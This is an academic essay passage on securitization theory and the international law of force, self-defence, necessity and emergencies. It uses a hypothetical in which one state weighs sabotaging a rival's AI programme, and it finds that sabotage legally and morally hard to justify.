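State A's advisers could begin with a very small audience. To corrupt B's training software, they need the acceptance of the head of government, the intelligence chief, perhaps two ministers, and the technicians. They can cite secrecy as a respectable reason to leave out the diplomats and the legal adviser. The ministers included would depend on the advisers for the estimate that B is only months away.

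The attack on the power station is different because A cannot hide an explosion. It might deny responsibility for a while, but its parliament, its allies and the Security Council would soon ask why the attack happened. The government would then have to defend its claim of mortal danger before people who had no part in the decision. By then B might have struck back, and A's parliament would be voting on how to fight a war it had not been asked to approve.

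## What counts as an extraordinary measure

State A's ministers could respond to State B's programme by increasing a research budget or by blowing up a power station. Securitization theory needs a way to tell which response takes the matter out of ordinary politics. The 1998 book *Security* offers a test, but its wording can be read in two ways.

### Breaking rules, or permission to break them

The test includes "breaking free of rules", so on a strict reading somebody has to break a rule. Floyd compares this with a passage on the previous page, where the Copenhagen authors "do not push the demand so high" as to require an emergency measure. In that passage, the claim only has to make rule-breaking legitimate. Elsewhere they write that the actor will "typically" override the rules, which allows for actors who don't.

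The two readings differ whenever the measure turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose A's cabinet approves the sabotage, and B abandons its programme before any agent has set out. A then has permission to break the rules but has not broken any. Floyd finds a similar puzzle in securitizing moves against a hostile actor, which she treats as partly a warning to that actor. If the actor heeds the warning, the speaker has no reason to do anything more, so by the strict test the securitization has failed even though the warning worked.

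Floyd suggests that the book in effect adds a third stage after the move and its acceptance, in which extraordinary measures make the securitization "successful". She is unhappy that this lets scholars decide what counts as success in a theory in which security is whatever the participants make of it. In her own 2016 definition, securitization succeeds when the actor, or someone under the actor's orders, changes behaviour and justifies the change by the threat. The new behaviour may be ordinary, so a government that calls smuggling a threat and moves two patrol boats to deal with it would qualify.

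This definition follows the way officials talk, but it no longer separates claims that affect the rules from claims that don't. Floyd narrows it again when she turns to ethics. Her book *The Morality of Security* (2019) is about when securitization is justified, and she explains in *Symposium introduction* that this question matters most for measures that reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable because of the harm or violence involved.

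Roe objects to this in the same 2022 symposium. He argues that, for the Copenhagen School, the exception lies in how a government reaches its decision, quickly and silently instead of through debate. A legislature can deliberate for months and still authorize something brutal. Floyd replies that the process and the outcome are hard to separate, since handing power to a small elite is itself an outcome of securitization.

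Both have a point, and the simplest solution is to ask two questions about every case. The first is whether the issue has been securitized. A's cabinet has securitized B's programme once it accepts that it is no longer bound by the ordinary rules, even if the sabotage never happens. The second is how far A then departs from the rules, and from which ones.

### Schmitt and the exception

The idea that a ruler may set rules aside in an emergency has a precedent in the work of Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens by defining the sovereign as the one who decides on the exception. Schmitt meant that no constitution can list every emergency in advance or specify what each will require, so somebody has to judge that the normal situation has ended and decide how to respond. In his view, that person holds the highest power in the state,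 regardless of what is written in the constitution, and the legal order depends on that person's decision.

The international relations scholar Michael Williams found this reasoning in securitization theory. In Floyd's account, Williams argues that a securitizing actor is most effective when it operates legitimately beyond rules that would otherwise bind it, much as Schmitt's sovereign does. Jef Huysmans, cited by Baele and Thomson, likewise compared the move from normal politics to security with Schmitt's idea that a radical break can found a political community. If this is right, a security claim can suspend procedures and also settle who belongs to the community and who is its enemy.

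Wæver's early work invites comparison with Schmitt because it let elites securitize an issue by declaring it a threat. The comparison is less exact once the theory requires an audience. *Concepts of politics in securitization studies* (Gad and Petersen, 2011) describes the wholly Schmittian version of the theory, in which a sovereign simply imposes its will, as largely a straw man. Wæver says he designed the theory to fit the thought of Hannah Arendt, for whom politics is something people do together. On that view, an actor can't securitize an issue alone.

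Schmitt's account also barely covers what happens between the decision and its execution. According to a commentary in boundary 2 online, he imagines sovereignty as a moment when norms, rules and the usual order offer no resistance. Real governments work through officials who ask for written authority, lawyers who draft it and courts that may later strike it down. A theory of who decides on the exception can't predict what these people will do.

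### Security as routine

Didier Bigo, whose work on border control suggested that securitization might happen without speeches, goes further in doubting that the exception matters. He and the scholars associated with him, often called the Paris School, study police officers, customs officials, intelligence analysts and the firms that supply them. These professionals compete for budgets and influence, and they apply methods from one problem to another, such as using a technique for catching traffickers to screen migrants. According to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, the Paris School can't be treated as part of securitization theory, though it uses closely related concepts, such as "insecuritization".

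Baele and Thomson list some of the practices that researchers in this tradition examine: border fences, links between security databases and other records, and the way professionals arrange their meetings. Through such practices, officials can treat people as dangerous without anyone making a securitizing move. For example, the European Union's Eurodac system began in 2003 as a fingerprint database for working out which country should handle an asylum claim. Since 2015, police forces have also been able to search asylum seekers' fingerprints in it when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. No government had to declare an emergency to give them this access.

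Huysmans, in his book on migration and asylum in Europe, likewise treats security policy as a continuous, gradual process shaped by earlier developments. He later wrote of "little security nothings", small routine steps that look trivial one at a time. Wæver, quoted by Floyd, asked how Huysmans knows that these undramatic practices are security at all if researchers recognize security by the language of emergency.

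The Paris School explains well how the means of emergency action come to exist. By the time A's advisers speak to the head of government, analysts have spent years mapping B's data centres, and technicians have found ways into its software. But routine alone is a poor explanation for an attack on a power station, because someone has to order the attack, and the order breaks a rule that everyone involved knows about.

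### Four grades of measure

Many measures fall between routine administration and Schmitt's exception. Floyd proposes a legal definition that covers some of them. In a liberal democracy, a measure is exceptional if the state passes new laws to address the threat, grants emergency powers, or uses its existing security apparatus on a problem that apparatus has not handled before. This standard is more realistic than total suspension of the law, but it does not distinguish a government that uses its emergency powers from one that exceeds them. Sorting measures into four grades by their distance from the ordinary rules makes that distinction.

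Giving an issue *extra priority and money* leaves the rules as they are. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the United States Congress passed the National Defense Education Act. In the Act, Congress cited national security and a "present emergency", and provided close to a billion dollars, largely for student loans and the teaching of science and languages.

*Emergency powers provided by law* let governments suspend some ordinary protections. France declared a state of emergency under a 1955 statute after the Paris attacks of November 2015, in which 130 people died. Officials could then order house searches without a judge's warrant and confine people to their homes.

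*Strained readings of the law* let a government claim that it is acting legally, but on an argument that many independent lawyers reject. In September 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt gave Britain fifty old destroyers in return for leases on bases, and he told Congress that the exchange prepared the continent's defence against grave danger. A 1917 statute forbade sending warships to a country at war. Attorney General Robert Jackson advised that the statute covered only ships built to be sent to such a country, but the constitutional scholar Edward Corwin denounced his opinion.

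*Open breach* means acting against a rule without seriously claiming that the rule allows it. On 4 August 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told parliament that the German invasion of neutral Belgium violated international law. He pleaded that necessity knows no law, and said Germany would make good the wrong once it had reached its military goal.

The grades measure how far an act departs from ordinary law, not how much harm it does. A lawful state of emergency can ruin more lives than an unlawful search. The same act can also have different grades in different legal systems. In 1914, for example, German domestic law did not bar the invasion. On the strict reading of the 1998 test, Congress's spending on schools was not securitization, however urgent the language.

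### Detention and interrogation after September 2001

The United States first responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 with the milder grades of extraordinary measure. Within days Congress approved 40 billion dollars in emergency spending and authorized the president to use force against those responsible. In October it passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers. The treatment of prisoners is harder to classify because the government's lawyers put so much work into its legal basis.

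In December 2001 two lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that federal courts probably could not hear petitions from foreigners held at the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. They reasoned that Cuba kept formal sovereignty over the land. The first prisoners arrived two weeks later. In February 2002 President Bush determined that the Geneva Conventions did not protect members of al-Qaeda and that captured Taliban fighters did not qualify as prisoners of war.

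In August 2002 the same office addressed the law on interrogation. Torture was a crime under American law, and the United States had joined a convention that allows no exceptional circumstances, including war, to justify it, so a plea of necessity would have failed under the treaty. The office argued instead that physical pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain of organ failure or death, wording it took partly from statutes about medical benefits. A companion memorandum approved ten techniques for use on a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. One was waterboarding, which makes a person feel that he is drowning. CIA interrogators used it on him at least 83 times that month.

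Both policies count as strained readings of the law, since the government claimed throughout that it was obeying the law. The Supreme Court rejected the argument about Guantánamo in 2004, and in 2006 it held that a basic provision of the Geneva Conventions did apply to the conflict with al-Qaeda. The Office of Legal Counsel withdrew its definition of torture in 2004, after the memorandum had leaked. Waterboarding breached the torture convention from the first day, but the government kept its reading secret from anyone who might have pointed this out in time.

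The philosopher Giorgio Agamben saw Guantánamo as a modern version of Schmitt's exception, a place where the state had stripped prisoners of legal standing. The legal scholar Fleur Johns argued almost the opposite in *Guantánamo Bay and the Annihilation of the Exception* (2005). She found that law regulated the camp extensively. Officials classified each prisoner, convened tribunals to confirm the classification, reviewed it every year, and wrote detailed rules for military trials. Schmitt's exception requires someone to face a choice that no rule settles. In Johns's account, officials at Guantánamo could always point to a procedure, so nobody had to feel responsible for deciding. If she is right, critics who ask only for more legal process may reinforce the system they object to.

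Her argument fits detention better than interrogation. The memorandum on torture also claimed that Congress could not restrict how the president, as commander-in-chief, had enemies questioned in wartime, which is close to Schmitt's position. But the claim appeared in a legal opinion, because CIA officers wanted written assurance that they would not be prosecuted. Their sense of mortal danger changed what they asked their lawyers for, but the law still mattered to them.

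### When the exception becomes normal

Some measures adopted after the September 11 attacks do not fit these accounts of extraordinary measures well because nobody meant them to end. The legal scholar Fiona de Londras raises this problem in her reply to Floyd. Seventeen days after the attacks, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which required every UN member to change its criminal law to suppress the financing of terrorism. Nearly all reported on their progress within months. Later resolutions required states to collect airline passenger data and build biometric databases.

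These duties were unprecedented when the Council imposed them, but they were also lawful and permanent. De Londras dislikes both ways of describing them. If only temporary emergency measures count as extraordinary, the largest security project of the century so far was ordinary politics. If the project was a securitization, a theory concerned only with exceptions offers no way to judge it. France did something similar on a smaller scale in October 2017, when a statute turned milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law just before the emergency expired.

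The grade given to a measure therefore holds only for a particular date. House searches that needed a state of emergency in 2016 may need only a statute two years later, and the next government will judge its own emergency measures against that new baseline.

In *Is securitization theory racist?* (2020), Alison Howell and Melanie Richter-Montpetit attack the theory's baseline of normal politics. They argue that the Copenhagen School pictures normal politics as reasoned, civilized dialogue and securitization as a lapse into something more primitive. In their view, this makes European democracy the standard, places African politics nearer to a state of nature, and hides the violence that liberal states have routinely inflicted on colonized and Black people. If so, returning to normal politics would not bring relief to the people it was already harming.

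Wæver and Buzan answered in the same journal that year. They rejected the charge of racism and accused their critics of "deepfake methodology", by which they meant taking fragments out of context and assembling them into a position nobody held. Their defenders can also point to the 1998 definition, which refers to rules that would otherwise bind. A rule can bind without being just, so one can accept the definition without admiring the rules that securitization suspends.

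That answer defends the definition, but not the theory's general preference for desecuritization, which assumes that ordinary politics is usually the better place for an issue. Guantánamo's own history supports the critics. In the early 1990s the United States held thousands of Haitian asylum seekers at the base as a matter of immigration control, and it kept more than two hundred of them there until 1993 because they or their relatives had HIV. In the symposium, the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale similarly argues that police violence and unequal health care in the United States amount to an existential threat to African Americans, one that elections, lawsuits and reform have failed to remove. Whether or not "existential" is the right word, a scholar who records how far a measure departs from the rules must still ask whom those rules were protecting.

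### Floyd's conditions and State A

In her theory of just securitization, Floyd tries to specify when the departure from ordinary rules is morally permissible. She adapts the just war tradition, the long-running debate about when war is right and how soldiers may fight it. She sets five demanding conditions for starting a securitization, and State A's plan has difficulty meeting most of them.

There must be an objective existential threat, meaning a sufficiently probable danger to the survival or essential character of what is threatened. A state that kept its flag but took orders from B would have lost its essential character, so this kind of danger qualifies. Whether it is probable enough is less clear, because the ministers' only estimate comes from the advisers who want to act on it.

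The referent object must also deserve defending. Floyd argues that a political order does if it meets a minimum of its people's basic needs and respects the needs of outsiders. A decent State A would meet this standard, though less clearly if it intended to use its own system to dictate terms to everyone else.

A's leaders must sincerely intend to protect the state's independence. Sabotage would also leave A ahead in the race, so an observer could not easily tell whether they acted to protect that independence or to gain the lead. One piece of evidence would be whether A offered to limit its own programme once B's had stopped.

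The expected good must outweigh the expected harm, and only the good named in the original claim counts. A can't include the commercial value of its lead. The expected harm includes the deaths at the power station, possible power cuts to homes and hospitals, and the risk of war.

Finally, the plan must be more likely to protect A than less harmful alternatives are. Corrupting B's training software or destroying a power station might delay B by months, but B could repair the damage and would then have a reason to hurry. A would have to show that talks or inspections were less likely to protect it. Wolfendale thinks this condition is too strict for oppressed groups, since it would condemn slave revolts that had no real prospect of success. Her objection does not help A, because A is a state with diplomats, allies and other options.

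Three further conditions on conduct require the measures to address only the threat in question, do as little harm as possible, and respect certain human rights. The two halves of A's plan differ under these conditions. Corrupting the software is aimed at the dangerous system and might injure nobody, while the explosion would reach people who have nothing to do with it. Floyd also requires A to end the emergency once the danger has passed, or immediately if the emergency was never justified.

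She does not require A to try everything else first. If the evidence favours sabotage over negotiation, A may begin with sabotage. In a later chapter, *When is securitization morally required*, she argues that securitization becomes a duty only after less harmful options have been tried once and demonstrably failed. Much then depends on forecasts made by frightened advisers.

The criminologist Ian Loader doubts that anyone would apply such tests in time, noting that a securitizing actor's whole case is that delay will be fatal. Floyd admits that some of the tests are hard to answer. Loader's objection is strongest in a crisis lasting hours. A's ministers have months, according to their own advisers, which is long enough to ask for a second estimate and to sound out B. If they refuse to spend a week on either, the deadline is not their real reason for refusing.

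A could not justify the explosion on the facts its ministers have, and it would need much better evidence to justify the software attack. Floyd allows that perhaps no real securitization has ever met all her conditions. If A's plan met them, its leaders would be morally permitted to act, but the Charter's ban on force would still apply to the power station.

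## How international law treats a claim of survival

International law has its own rules for states that believe their survival is threatened. State A's legal adviser could cite several of them to the cabinet, each with conditions. The adviser would have to assess corrupting software and blowing up a power station separately, because the two parts of the plan break different rules.

### Self-defence against an attack that has not happened

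Lawyers usually begin with the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that supplied rebels against British rule in Canada. In December 1837 a British party crossed the Niagara River, boarded the boat in New York State, set it on fire and cut it loose above the falls. At least one American died. Britain pleaded self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, answered that Britain had to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Leys calls this the commonly accepted standard for force used before an attack in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*.

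Lawyers now test such force against three conditions. *Imminence* means the attack is about to happen. *Necessity* means nothing milder than force would stop it. *Proportionality* limits the force to what stopping the attack requires. In a 1996 dissent at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, the British judge Rosalyn Higgins explained that the defender's weapons need not match the attacker's. A state may answer a torpedo with a missile if it uses no more force than it needs.

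Article 51 of the UN Charter complicates matters because it allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein, whom Leys quotes, reads this wording as ruling out preventive force. Thomas Franck, an American international lawyer, thought it absurd to make a state wait for a first strike that might be decisive. In 2004 a panel of former ministers and diplomats, reporting to the UN secretary-general, accepted force against an imminent attack. It told states that feared a more distant danger to take their evidence to the Security Council.

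Force against an imminent attack is *anticipatory self-defence*, which many governments accept. *Preventive force* targets a danger that a state expects but that is not imminent, and few governments defend it openly. Some lawyers and officials have tried to broaden what counts as imminent. The 2002 US National Security Strategy proposed adapting the concept to enemies who might use weapons of mass destruction without visible preparation. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published principles for dealing with armed groups. Their criteria for imminence include how probable and how grave an attack is, and whether there will be another chance to stop it.

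A's best argument for the explosion draws on the question about another chance: A could argue that nobody will be able to do anything about B's system once it works. But even Bethlehem's principles assume that an armed attack is coming. A's advisers predict that B will be able to dictate terms, but they have no evidence that B intends to use force. The plan fails immediately on Dinstein's reading, and it fails on Webster's because the cabinet has months to deliberate.

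A also can't claim that B is breaking the law by building the system. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted it. Lubin argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that the law on force concentrates on how wars start and how soldiers fight them, and barely covers peacetime preparation, including the design of military AI. He wants lawyers to fill this gap. For now, B's programme breaches no obligation, so A can't present the sabotage as a lawful response to a breach.

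A's advisers might also be wrong about B. The Charter does not specify whether an honest mistake excuses a state that uses force. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and several other governments seemed to agree. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic has tentatively proposed an allowance for honest and reasonable mistakes in on-the-spot reactions, which would not cover a cabinet that had months to check its facts.

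Threatening the strike first, to give B a chance to stop, would not help A either. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is also illegal.

### Necessity as a separate plea

"Necessity" is also the name of a plea, unrelated to self-defence, that excuses the breach of an obligation. Wæver modelled his account of security claims on this kind of plea, but the legal plea is much narrower than his account.

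The International Law Commission, a body of jurists that codifies law for the UN, set out the conditions for a plea of necessity in Article 25 of its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. The plea also fails if the obligation excludes it or if the state helped to create the emergency.

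Britain's response to the *Torrey Canyon* disaster fits these conditions well. In March 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and leaked oil. After salvage failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested.

Hungary had less success with its plea of necessity over a dam project on the Danube. It had agreed to build the dams with Czechoslovakia, but stopped work in 1989 and later cited dangers to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997. It found that the dangers were too uncertain, that Hungary had other ways of dealing with them, and that Hungary had helped to bring the situation about. However, the judges accepted that a peril can count as imminent even if it is far off, as long as it is certain and inevitable.

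Article 26 rules out a plea of necessity for any breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. The commission counted the ban on aggression among these norms. The exclusion makes sense because necessity, unlike self-defence, can excuse harm to a state that has done nothing wrong. If it could excuse an invasion, any government that felt endangered could attack a neighbour and call the attack regrettable but necessary, as Bethmann Hollweg did over Belgium in 1914. The Charter also provides for emergencies involving force, through Article 51 and the powers of the Security Council, and a general plea of necessity would let states avoid the conditions those provisions set.

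The plea of necessity therefore does not cover destroying the power station. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes a state's use of any weapons against another state's territory, and allows no political, economic or military justification. Some lawyers have argued that a minor incursion might fall short of aggression and leave room for necessity, but the destruction of a major power station is hard to call minor.

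Corrupting the software is a closer case. If it causes no physical damage, many lawyers would not call it a use of force. It might still violate B's sovereignty or the rule against intervention in another state's affairs, and A could plead necessity for either breach. A would have to show that talks or inspections could not protect it, and that B's programme is less essential to B than A's independence is to A. A's own programme also makes the plea harder, since B may be hurrying because A is. Even if the plea succeeded, A might owe B compensation.

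### What the Court declined to decide in 1996

One sentence in the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) seems more promising for A. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The Court replied with an advisory opinion, which does not bind states.

The judges agreed unanimously that nuclear force is unlawful if it breaches Article 2(4) of the Charter and fails to meet the requirements of Article 51. A majority also concluded that using nuclear weapons would "generally" violate humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war and requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. But the majority could not say definitively whether their use would be lawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. Lawyers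 call this a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear".

The fourteen judges split seven to seven on this paragraph, so President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote decided it. Some judges voted against it because it gave no answer, including both judges who thought nuclear weapons were sometimes lawful and judges who thought they never were. Shigeru Oda of Japan voted against it because he thought the Court should not have taken the question.

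Guillaume (1996), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Guillaume*, went furthest in favour of survival. He argued that no legal system could deprive one of its subjects of the right to defend its existence, and that states are free to act as they choose if the law gives no guidance in that situation. He voted against the paragraph because it only implied this conclusion. Carl-August Fleischhauer of Germany voted for the paragraph and reached a similar but narrower conclusion. He gave self-defence and humanitarian law equal rank, and would have allowed a state under deadly attack to use nuclear weapons as a last resort if it met every condition of self-defence.

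The *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* described a "titanic tension between State practice and legal principle". The nuclear powers had deployed their weapons for fifty years, and much of the world had accepted deterrence. Schwebel thought that Iraq may have refrained from using chemical and biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War because of a threat it took to be nuclear, and he considered that threat lawful. He also thought that the Court, having no opinion on the most important question about force, would have done better to decline the request.

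Koroma (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma*, objected that the majority had created a new category, "survival of the State", outside the Charter. He saw in it the old right of self-preservation, which governments had once used as a pretext for violating their neighbours' sovereignty. He held that the right of self-defence exists within the law, and cited the Nuremberg tribunal, which in 1946 rejected the argument that each state is the final judge of whether it acted in self-defence.

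Higgins worried instead that the majority's answer might allow an attack to violate humanitarian law and still be lawful because a state's survival was at stake. The nuclear powers had not asked for this exception, and had told the Court that any use of their weapons would have to comply with the rules on both starting and fighting a war.

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* points out that if nuclear weapons are lawful at all, necessity and proportionality would already confine their use to extreme self-defence. This makes the majority's uncertainty look much less narrow, because it covers almost the only case in which anyone could defend using the weapons.

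Bedjaoui denied that the Court had left open the possibility of legality. He also thought it rash to rank the survival of a state above that of humanity. His reading and Guillaume's are hard to reconcile, and neither has the support of a majority of the judges.

Neither would help A, because B has not attacked it. The International Court of Justice linked a state's right to survival to self-defence "in accordance with Article 51", and its doubt was about what a state already entitled to defend itself may do. Even Guillaume wrote that states must meet the Charter's conditions to use any kind of weapon.

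### Emergencies in human rights law and trade law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted in 1966, allows for emergencies without leaving everything to the government that declares one. Under Article 4, a government that has officially proclaimed an emergency "which threatens the life of the nation" may suspend some of its obligations under the treaty. Lawyers call this *derogation*. The government may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, must tell the other parties which provisions it has suspended and why, and can't discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion. It can't suspend certain rights at all, including freedom from torture and slavery.

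States may not suspend the right to life, even in an emergency. The International Court of Justice noted in 1996 that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights continues to apply in war, except where Article 4 lets states suspend particular rights, and that the right not to be killed arbitrarily applies even in hostilities. Whether a particular killing in war is arbitrary depends on the law of armed conflict.

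After September 2001, the British government invoked the emergency clauses of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights to derogate from the right to liberty, so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against the government by eight to one. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency, but objected that the detentions were not strictly required and applied only to foreigners, although British suspects posed a similar danger. Lord Hoffmann alone denied that terrorism threatened the life of the nation.

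If it met these conditions, A could use derogation at home, for example to detain people suspected of spying in its laboratories. It could not use derogation to justify the sabotage, because Article 4 requires emergency measures to be consistent with a state's other obligations under international law, which include the ban on force.

An exception in trade law seems to give governments more freedom. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, including in time of war or another emergency in international relations. For decades governments disagreed about whether anyone could review such a decision.

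In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a World Trade Organization panel rejected Russia's argument that it alone could judge its security needs. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking goods travelling by road and rail from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also thought the matter beyond review. The panel held that it could check whether a war or emergency existed, and that ordinary political or economic disputes do not qualify.

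The WTO panel in Russia – Traffic in Transit let each state define its essential security interests, provided it did so in good faith and not to avoid its trade obligations. The state's measures also had to have a plausible connection with those interests. The further the emergency was from armed conflict, the more fully the state had to explain its security interests. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had plainly reached an emergency by 2014.

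In December 2022, other WTO panels took the same approach and ruled against the United States, finding that no such emergency justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The US government replied that its national security was not for the WTO to judge. It appealed to an appellate body that no longer had any members, which left the rulings without legal effect.

If A stopped selling chips to B, it could invoke the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT and might well win, depending on how bad relations had become. But the exception applies only to GATT obligations, so it has no bearing on the power station.

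### Another rule, or no rule

On one reading of these cases, a claim of survival moves a state from one legal rule to another. A government that invokes self-defence becomes subject to the conditions of Article 51 instead of the general ban on force. Derogation and Article XXI work in a similar way. If this is right, a state that meets the conditions is using an exception within ordinary law, even if its leaders spoke of mortal danger, and the Copenhagen School's phrase "breaking free of rules" does not describe what it has done.

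The rival reading is that a rule no longer exists if the claimant decides whether an exception to it applies. Koroma quotes the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, who examined this problem after states renounced war in the 1928 Kellogg–Briand Pact. The signatories had declared that each state alone could decide when it needed to go to war in self-defence. Lauterpacht found this position self-contradictory, because those states claimed a legal right while denying that the law could evaluate it. He thought the right was absolute in the sense that no law could ignore it, but that courts still had to decide whether, and for how long, force had been necessary.

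The political scientist Ian Hurd (2017) takes the criticism further in *How to Do Things with International Law*. He argues that the ban on war, which most lawyers treat as a restraint that governments sometimes evade, also permits and legitimates force. Since the Charter accepts self-defence, a government that describes its war as defensive can present it as lawful and gain support that it might not get by citing its interests. Its conduct is then used to interpret the rule, so the meaning of self-defence can widen to cover what powerful states already do. On this view, A's lawyers would be useful to the advisers, because a letter to the Security Council citing Article 51 could make the explosion look like law enforcement.

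Hurd explains why governments that use force rarely say that the law doesn't matter, but his account is weaker on claims that fail. In 1986 the International Court of Justice rejected the American argument that operations against Nicaragua were collective self-defence, and in 2022 trade panels rejected the national security case for tariffs. If invoking an exception were enough to make an act legal, both claims would have succeeded. But the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the Nicaragua judgment, which supports Hurd's view of what powerful states can do with a legal claim.

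The first reading better describes what the law requires, but the second is closer to how leaders decide on force, since they judge their own claim when they give the order and any independent review comes later, if at all. The British detainees could challenge the government's claim in court while the emergency lasted. B could take A to the International Court of Justice only if both had accepted its jurisdiction, and by then the power station would already have been destroyed.

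### Why AI would strain imminence most

When nobody else can review a claim in time, the condition of imminence is a major restraint on it. It ties the claim to events that other people can examine, such as troops massing at a border or missiles being fuelled, though such evidence can still mislead. Leys recalls the Soviet submarine B-59, which was carrying nuclear torpedoes when American ships surrounded it with practice depth charges in October 1962. Its crew thought they were under attack, but the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, did not believe this and refused to consent to a launch. He had poor information, but it concerned something happening around him. A's ministers have only a forecast of what B's software will be able to do in a few months and how B's leaders will use it.

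The timing also differs from that of an invasion, where evidence of an attack usually grows while there is still time to resist. The best time to interfere with an AI system is during training, before anyone can be sure what it will do. If A's advisers are right, A can no longer interfere once the system works, so it would have to act before the danger was imminent or not at all. Franck's objection to waiting for a decisive first strike is stronger here than in most conventional cases, but his argument concerned a military strike.

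Necessity and proportionality would also be harder to apply. Lawyers could still ask whether talks might work and how many people the explosion would kill, but they would find it harder to say how much force is enough, because there is no particular attack to measure it against.

Relaxing the imminence requirement for state A would also relax it for state B, whose government can make the same forecast about A's AI programme. If a rival's expected lead in AI justified force, each state could lawfully strike the other first, and the law of self-defence would no longer distinguish a defender from an aggressor.

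The Court's reasoning in the Danube case might offer a substitute, since it accepts a distant peril if that peril is certain and inevitable. But this test is part of the plea of necessity, which cannot excuse aggression. A would also struggle to meet the test with a forecast about a system that B has not finished training. A would then have to turn to the Security Council, where B may have a veto.

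## What existential framing does to each reason for obeying

If no legal exception covers the destruction of B's power station, the law will restrain A only if A's leaders still have reasons to obey it. Each theory of compliance offers such a reason, based on an assumption about the state making the decision. When leaders believe their state's survival is threatened, that belief undermines some of these assumptions but has little effect on others.

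Nobody can measure how well these reasons work, even in calm times. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) know of no evidence for the American lawyer Louis Henkin's claim that nearly all states meet nearly all their obligations nearly all the time, and they find it hard to imagine any. They ask, for example, whether Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia would offset its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They think the opposite claim, that states keep their word only when it serves their interests, is just as untestable. Arguments about how a survival claim affects compliance therefore rest largely on theory, with a few historical cases as a check.

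### Retaliation, reciprocity and reputation

In *How International Law Works* (2008), the American legal scholar Andrew Guzman tries to explain why states comply with international law. He treats them as selfish and rational, and does not assume that they have any respect for law. According to the political scientist Thompson's summary, reciprocity, retaliation and reputation still give such states reasons to obey.

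The legal scholar Brewster notes that Guzman treats reputation as a major reason states comply, perhaps the main one, and expects it to work where the other two reasons are too weak. A state that signs a treaty risks damaging its reputation if it later breaks the treaty.

A reputation for keeping treaties restrains a state only if the state expects to need it. A's ministers believe that B may soon decide which treaties A signs, so A's reputation looks to them like something they are about to lose anyway. But if the sabotage works, A survives and has to deal with governments that remember what it did. Those governments might treat a breach under extreme pressure as a poor guide to how A will behave over fishing quotas, or they might conclude that A will attack anyone whose research frightens it.

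Reciprocity is a reason to obey only if A benefits from B's continued restraint. A does benefit now, since B could sabotage A's data centres too. But the advisers predict that B will soon be strong enough to ignore any bargain. If they are right, A would be giving up its best chance to strike in return for a few months of restraint.

Existential framing weakens fear of retaliation least. B could strike back next week, before the date when A's advisers expect to lose their independence, and a large enough war could destroy A as surely as B's system could.

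Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008) accepts that Guzman has found the best arguments for why states comply, but doubts that any of them explains compliance with certain multilateral treaties, such as the one that created the International Criminal Court. Reciprocity and retaliation are weak there because a government that shelters a suspect from the court may injure no particular state badly enough to provoke a response. The objection has less force against the UN Charter, which is also multilateral, because a government that blows up a power station has an obvious victim.

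### Help for governments that want to comply

Chayes and Chayes think states seldom break treaties deliberately. They blame unclear rules, weak administration, and slow social and economic change. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it controls. Most of the others were developing countries whose administrations could not collect the figures without technical help, so the members set up a group of experts to deal with the problem.

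This kind of help works on governments that intend to comply. A's breach would be deliberate. Its ministers know that the Charter forbids blowing up a foreign power station, and they could comply without technical assistance.

Chayes and Chayes accept that states sometimes breach treaties deliberately, especially when the circumstances behind the original bargain have changed a great deal, as A's advisers say they have. Some treaties provide for such a claim. The arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union let either side withdraw at short notice if extraordinary events jeopardized its "supreme interests", and in 2002 the United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The Charter has no equivalent clause, so a government has no lawful way to withdraw from the ban on force.

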